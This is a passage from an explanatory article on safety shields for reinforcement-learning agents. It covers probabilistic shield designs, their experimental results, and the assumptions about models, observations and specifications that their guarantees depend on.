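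The proof needs only five states. Suppose chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side it can choose a safe action or one that certainly leads to a crash, and the limit on the risk of crashing is 0.5. A policy that crashes on only one side has a risk of exactly 0.5, so a maximally permissive shield must leave it alone. A policy that crashes on both sides has a risk of 1, so a safe shield must stop it on at least one side. If that is the left side, the shield must also stop the policy that crashes only on the left, because the two policies behave identically there. But that policy's risk is within the limit. The same argument applies on the right.

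A shield observes a single run, but the limit concerns all the runs that could have happened. Even with a complete record of its run, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in another, so it has to assume something about the other runs. Heck and colleagues construct several shields that make different assumptions.

The optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere. It keeps a running total of the extra risk taken so far, with each risk weighted by the probability of getting that far. Once an action would push the total over the budget, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the four-step example, the first B uses 0.1 and a second would add 0.9 × 0.1, making 0.19, so the shield blocks it. This fixes the flaw in that example with little computation. But in the example with two sides, each crash uses only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5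 of the budget, so the shield allows both. It never blocks a policy that is within the limit, but it guarantees only that each individual run could have come from a safe policy.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour elsewhere. It is safe, but it blocks the crash on both sides, and in the experiments it permitted no more than an absolute shield.

A saturated shield fixes in advance how the risk is shared out, for instance by allowing the crash on the left and never on the right. It is safe, and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. Such shields always exist, but the team has no algorithm that computes one directly, so they approach one step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's past choices. They allow each choice if the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit still meets the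 risk limit. The order matters, because a useless early choice can use up risk and leave too little for a later one. The shield can also learn from the agent's choices between runs, but updating it during a run would destroy the guarantee.

The following results are for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety, with a limit of 0.2. Each entry gives the total risk and the share of actions the shield allowed. The "fixed margin" shield is a variant of the 2020 design that compares risks by subtraction instead of multiplication.

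| Shield | Drone delivery, 13 × 8 grid | Drone delivery, 21 × 15 grid | Power management |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 0.912 | 0.479 |
| Absolute | 0; 21% | 0; 16% | 0; 77% |
| Fixed margin | 0.240; 100% | 0.139; 92% | 0.479; 100% |
| Built from a log | 0.200; 66% | 0.200; 74% | 0.097; 91% |
| Updated between runs | 0.160; 54% | 0.197; 73% | 0.062; 87% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 0.054; 24% | 0; 16% | 0.155; 92% |

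The fixed-margin shield exceeded the limit on two of the three tasks. On the third, the larger grid, it met the limit and allowed the most actions, but nothing guaranteed that outcome. The original 2020 rule behaved exactly like the absolute shield, because a risk-free policy existed in every test. The log-built shield with memory and the shield updated between runs stayed within the limit and allowed far more actions than the absolute shield on both drone tasks. Without memory, the log-built shield allowed only slightly more actions than the absolute shield on the smaller grid and no more on the larger one. With other agents, the two shields with memory had a smaller advantage over the absolute shield on these tasks. When an agent on the smaller grid acted at random, both allowed 72 percent of its actions, the same as the absolute shield.

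These shields are fast enough for many uses, since even the slowest answered about 700 queries per second. They usually came close to their final permissiveness after around 40,000 construction steps. The largest model in the experiments had 87,000 states, compared with about a trillion in the safety-relevant part of a Pac-Man maze in 2020. The method also requires the complete MDP. Heck and colleagues expect to extend it to models that contain only the safety-relevant details, but say the guarantees will then need careful treatment.

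## What the guarantee assumes about the world and the specification

Engineers compute every shield from a model, so the proof that comes with it is a proof about the model. It carries over to a real machine only if the model fits the machine's surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues state exactly what this means for an absolute shield. Let *f* be the function that turns the real state *s* of the world into what the shield observes, such as a water level or a drone's cell. A run of the real system then produces a sequence of observations and actions, (*f*(*s*₀), *a*₀), (*f*(*s*₁), *a*₁) and so on. The model is an automaton that reads this sequence, and it must never enter its error state on a sequence that the real environment can produce. In short:

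sequences the real environment can produce ⊆ sequences the model allows

Extra behaviour in the model only restricts the agent unnecessarily, by making the shield guard against events that never happen, but if the model leaves out something the environment can do, the shield may fail to keep the agent safe. The model can therefore be coarse as long as it includes everything the real environment can do. It can have finitely many states even if the real environment has infinitely many, and the engineer doesn't need to know the exact dynamics.

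A probabilistic shield also relies on the model's probabilities. In the earlier example with a long wall, the shield allowed a move because two gusts in a row had a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025. If the real probability of a gust is 0.15, the risk is 0.0225, which is above the limit of 0.01, but the shield still allows the move. A single gust would not reveal the error, because the model allows gusts, so detecting it would require statistics from many flights.

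### A cart on a wet floor

Suppose an agent drives a cart towards the edge of a loading dock at one cell per second. It can keep driving or brake, and in the model a braking cart rolls at most one more cell before stopping. Let *d* be the number of cells left, so the cart falls at *d* = 0. A moving cart is in the winning region if *d* ≥ 2, because braking then leaves at least one cell. The shield lets the agent drive on at *d* = 3 and forces it to brake at *d* = 2.

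On a wet floor, a braking cart slides two cells. At *d* = 2 the shield applies the brake as designed, but the cart goes over the edge. The safety proof covered every response in the model, but the model did not include a two-cell slide. If the engineer adds that slide to the model, the winning region for a moving cart starts at *d* = 3 and the shield brakes one cell earlier.

A harmless slide can also cause trouble later. If the cart brakes at *d* = 10 and slides to *d* = 8, nothing falls, but the shield has observed something that its model rules out. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, such an observation leads to a "paradise state", from which the agent always wins the game. A shield in that state blocks nothing, so it would let the agent drive off the dock a few seconds later. Computing the shield requires this rule, because otherwise the environment could win the game with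 moves that the model rules out, but the rule is a poor response on a real machine. An engineer could use the paradise state as an alarm and stop the cart, since reaching it proves that the model is wrong.

The condition has stayed the same over the years, but Bloem and his co-authors have given it more prominence. In their conclusion, Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the "main downside" of their approach. They consider it unavoidable because nobody can know which actions are safe in a state without some description of how the environment works. The 2022 survey presents the issue as a difference between two fields, since most AI methods aim to do without a model and most formal methods require one. It adds that identifying a model of a large system is still hard. The 2025 article lists the dependence on a world model among the three key insights on its opening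 pages, and the first open question in its conclusion is how to obtain a reliable one.

### What the shield can observe

The function *f* must also be correct. If a camera system classifies a pedestrian as a shadow, the shield receives an observation of an empty road and lets the car drive on. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 article that a shield can keep the agent out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

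The early experiments avoided the problem. In the test with a simulated car, the software used the car's exact position to calculate which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away, and passed that list to the shield. On a real car, a camera or radar would have to supply this information, often through another neural network, and the shield's guarantee does not cover that network.

Engineers can deal with small errors by making the model more cautious. If the gauge in the water tank may be wrong by up to one litre, the shield can block opening the valve at readings above 92 litres instead of 93. Misclassification is harder to handle because it has no such bound. A network that usually recognises pedestrians may miss one at five metres. An engineer can use the probability of a miss to compute a probabilistic shield, but has to estimate that probability from tests, and fog or snow may change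 it.

Observations can also be correct but incomplete. A drone in fog might be either one or two cells from a wall, so the shield needs a single action that is safe in both positions and leaves the drone able to continue safely. The usual model is a partially observable MDP, for which computing a policy is hard or even undecidable. According to the 2025 article, a shield can avoid this difficulty by allowing only some of the safe actions, and Carr and colleagues (2023) built such shields for non-trivial examples. But Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, point out that this guarantee requires a known transition structure, meaning that the engineer knows which states can follow which. The method therefore handles uncertainty about the drone's position only if the engineer knows how the wind can move it.

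### Errors in the specification

Even with a perfect model, a shield enforces only what the specification requires. The survey covers specifications in less depth than models, and its main point about them is that safety can be hard to define mathematically, as when a robot has to touch a person. The rule "never touch the person" is easy to write, but it would stop a care robot from helping anyone out of bed. The engineer has to define which contact is safe, which may depend on force, speed, the part of the body and the person's health.

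Software can detect some mistakes in a specification. The simplest is a contradiction, which no behaviour can satisfy. For example, one rule might require a valve to stay open at all times while another requires it to close in the first second.

A specification can also be consistent but unachievable. Suppose the water tank's valve must keep each setting for a minute instead of three seconds. The rules are consistent, because if one litre flows in and one flows out every second, the valve can stay open forever without breaking any of them. But the environment can make them impossible to keep. If more flows in than out, the valve must close at some point. The outflow can then empty the tank unless the valve reopens, and once it reopens, a minute of inflow can add 120 litres to a tank that holds 100. The backward search detects this because the starting state falls outside the winning region.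 Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists in such a case, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible.

No tool can detect from the formula alone that a rule is missing. If the engineer forgets to write that the tank must not run dry, the remaining rules are still consistent and achievable. The software produces a shield without reporting an error, and the agent may drain the tank. The same formula would be a good specification for a tank that is allowed to run dry, so finding the mistake requires information about what people wanted.

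Examples of good and bad behaviour are one source of such information. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes 20 acceptable and 20 unacceptable runs and searches for a formula that separates them. The formula has a fixed form, in which the system must meet its obligations if the environment meets certain assumptions. The tool was tested on 60 specifications of hardware protocols from two benchmark collections, one of which bears the name of Bloem, who has worked on debugging specifications. It found an achievable formula for all 60, each within three minutes. It also found a formula for 38 of 60 problems from a synthesis competition, which don't have the fixed form.

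A formula can separate the acceptable runs from the unacceptable ones and still be wrong. Kouteili and colleagues describe a developer who wants the rule "whenever *a* happens, *b* eventually follows" and gets "*a* or not *b*" from a tool that looks for the shortest formula. Requiring formulas to have a fixed form, as they do, makes such answers less likely. But if none of the unacceptable runs shows a tank running dry, nothing in the examples would lead a tool of this kind to add the missing rule.

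### Continuous motion

A real drone changes position and speed continuously, rather than jumping from cell to cell, while its software switches between modes. According to the survey, maximally permissive enforcement is undecidable in general for such systems because many of their verification problems are undecidable.

No program can compute a maximally permissive shield for every system, because doing so would require solving the reachability problem, which is undecidable in general. If an agent's only choice is whether to start a system that then runs by itself, the shield must allow "start" exactly when the running system would never reach an unsafe state. Computing the shield therefore also determines whether the system can reach an unsafe state.

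Engineers can still get a safety guarantee if they restrict the systems they consider or accept a shield that blocks some safe actions. The survey gives an example of each. Goorden and colleagues computed a maximally permissive controller from a model whose discrete behaviour depends only on clocks. Cheng and colleagues used barrier functions, which mark off a safe part of the state space. Their functions have a simple form that is quick to compute but overly cautious.

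A recent design from Bloem and colleagues is cautious at first and can become less so as it runs. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) combines a simple, verified baseline controller with an advanced one that may contain a neural network. A switching program uses the model to predict where the advanced controller's next command could lead. If every possible result lies in the region where the baseline controller is proved safe, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the program tries to prove during operation that the baseline controller could also handle the new states. If that fails, it can search for a short sequence of actions that leads back to the proved region and add this sequence to the baseline controller. If neither attempt succeeds, the baseline controller takes over.

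The team tested this on a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. The baseline controller steers towards the middle of the track and stops. Computing the first safe region took about 20 minutes, and each later proof took less than a second. The first lap required many proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each. Repairing the baseline controller took 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, so the team recommends doing it in a simulator before the system goes into use.

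The proved region and the baseline controller adapt, but the model of the car stays fixed. It treats the car as a point that can change its speed instantly, so "stop" is always a safe command on the track. The proof does not cover a real racing car, which would keep moving for many metres after that command.

### Learning the model or doing without one

If nobody can write down a model, the agent might learn one from data, but it has to act to collect the data. Learning can only refine existing knowledge of the dynamics because, as the survey notes, nobody can guarantee even the first step if the dynamics are completely unknown.

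Goodall and Belardinelli show that the guarantee weakens as this knowledge decreases. Their method trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and switches to it when the main policy proposes an action that is too risky. If the transition probabilities are known, the method guarantees the chosen safety level from the start of training. If the agent estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns only the risk of each action, without a model, the method guarantees that the estimates eventually converge, which gives little assurance about accidents before then. A version for deep learning has guarantees only if its learned model is correctly calibrated.

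Another approach starts with a known model and measures only the disturbances, such as wind. The survey describes a method by Fisac and colleagues (2019) that adjusts the enforcer to the disturbances observed, so that the enforcer isn't needlessly cautious on a calm day. This relies on conditions not changing faster than the enforcer can react, and a sudden increase in disturbances can make the system temporarily unsafe. In the water tank, if the measured outflow has never exceeded half a litre per second, an adaptive shield might allow the agent to close the valve at 2.5 litres, since three seconds would drain at most 1.5. If the outflow jumps to one litre per second just after the valve closes, the tank runs dry before the valve may reopen. The original shield would have blocked the action because it always allowed for an outflow of one litre per second.

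Fulton and Platzer (2018) address what should happen once the model has failed. In their justified speculative control, as the survey describes it, the learner must choose from actions that a proved strategy allows until the environment behaves in a way the proof did not assume. From then on it may choose other actions, including unsafe ones. This resembles the paradise state, except that the learner can receive a measure of its distance from the modelled states and use it to return to them. This lowers the probability of an accident in a partly unknown environment but does not restore the guarantee.

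Bloem has also worked on systems for which no usable model exists. Maderbacher, Windisch and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Controllers for Continuous Blackbox Systems*, construct a controller by testing alone. The controller measures one quantity, such as temperature, and chooses settings to suit it. Each test returns a score *f*(*x*) for a combination *x* of measurement and settings, which is positive if the system meets its specification. The method assumes that the score cannot change too abruptly:

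|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *k* · ‖*x* − *y*‖

The number *k* is called a Lipschitz constant. A test with a positive score then proves that every combination within a distance of *f*(*x*)/*k* of the tested one is also acceptable. With a score of 0.6 and *k* = 3, the distance is 0.2. If a finite number of these neighbourhoods cover everything the controller might do, the tests prove it correct for infinitely many inputs.

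If the true constant is 6, each neighbourhood is half as wide and the supposed proof has gaps. Maderbacher and colleagues can estimate *k* by multiplying the steepest change seen in the tests by a safety factor, but they state that correctness cannot be guaranteed then. If the score can jump arbitrarily, no finite number of tests proves anything about the untested points.

They tried the method on an industrial circuit that supplies a reference voltage and current, with a controller that corrects for temperature. It succeeded in all 25 runs, while a simple search succeeded in 4 and an optimization tool in none. The circuit simulator took about 10 minutes per evaluation, so the team used a machine-learned substitute that took a second, and the proofs therefore apply to the substitute. The controller reacts only to the latest measurement, whereas a shield has to account for long sequences of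 actions. The work shows that a smoothness assumption can replace a detailed model for some control problems, but it does not provide a shield for a learner whose mistakes take time to cause harm.

### The dispute over open-ended settings

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) objects that methods such as probabilistic shielding need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, or fully known dynamics, or else do not scale to large problems. He argues that "such assumptions collapse" in open-ended settings, where people most need guarantees.

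The same objection applies to broader proposals that rely on a world model, such as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 article cites it only for the point that reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantees, so that paper's wider claims should not be attributed to Bloem.

Bloem and his co-authors offer the partial reply that a shield's model can leave out whatever does not affect safety. It can also be pessimistic. An engineer who cannot predict where a pedestrian will walk may still know how fast people can run, and can let the modelled pedestrian move at that speed in any direction.

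This reply is convincing where physical limits are known and there is enough room to respect them. On a narrow street, a car that allows for any pedestrian suddenly stepping off the pavement may be unable to move. The engineer must then exclude some behaviour that could happen, or accept some risk and estimate its probability.

Somebody also has to decide what is relevant. An engineer could reasonably leave temperature out of the delivery drone's model and so miss the risk of ice forming on the propellers. In a closed warehouse, engineers may be able to list most such possibilities, but in an open-ended setting the missing one is likely to be something nobody thought of. Social settings are harder still, because a limit on running speed does not limit how people might react to a misleading message, and "the reader is misled" is difficult to define as an unsafe state.

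Delgrange proposes that agents learn their own world models and track how reliable each part is. In his example, a delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor of a warehouse finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never observed a forklift there. A verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data. When the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a program, and a verifier would check it against the specification.

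This is a research agenda, and Delgrange reports no experiments. Marking unfamiliar routes would address one common gap in a learned model, but a forklift that appears once a month could be missing even from the data for a busy corridor. Checking the program against the specification would not reveal this gap, because a program that omits the forklift may still satisfy the specification.
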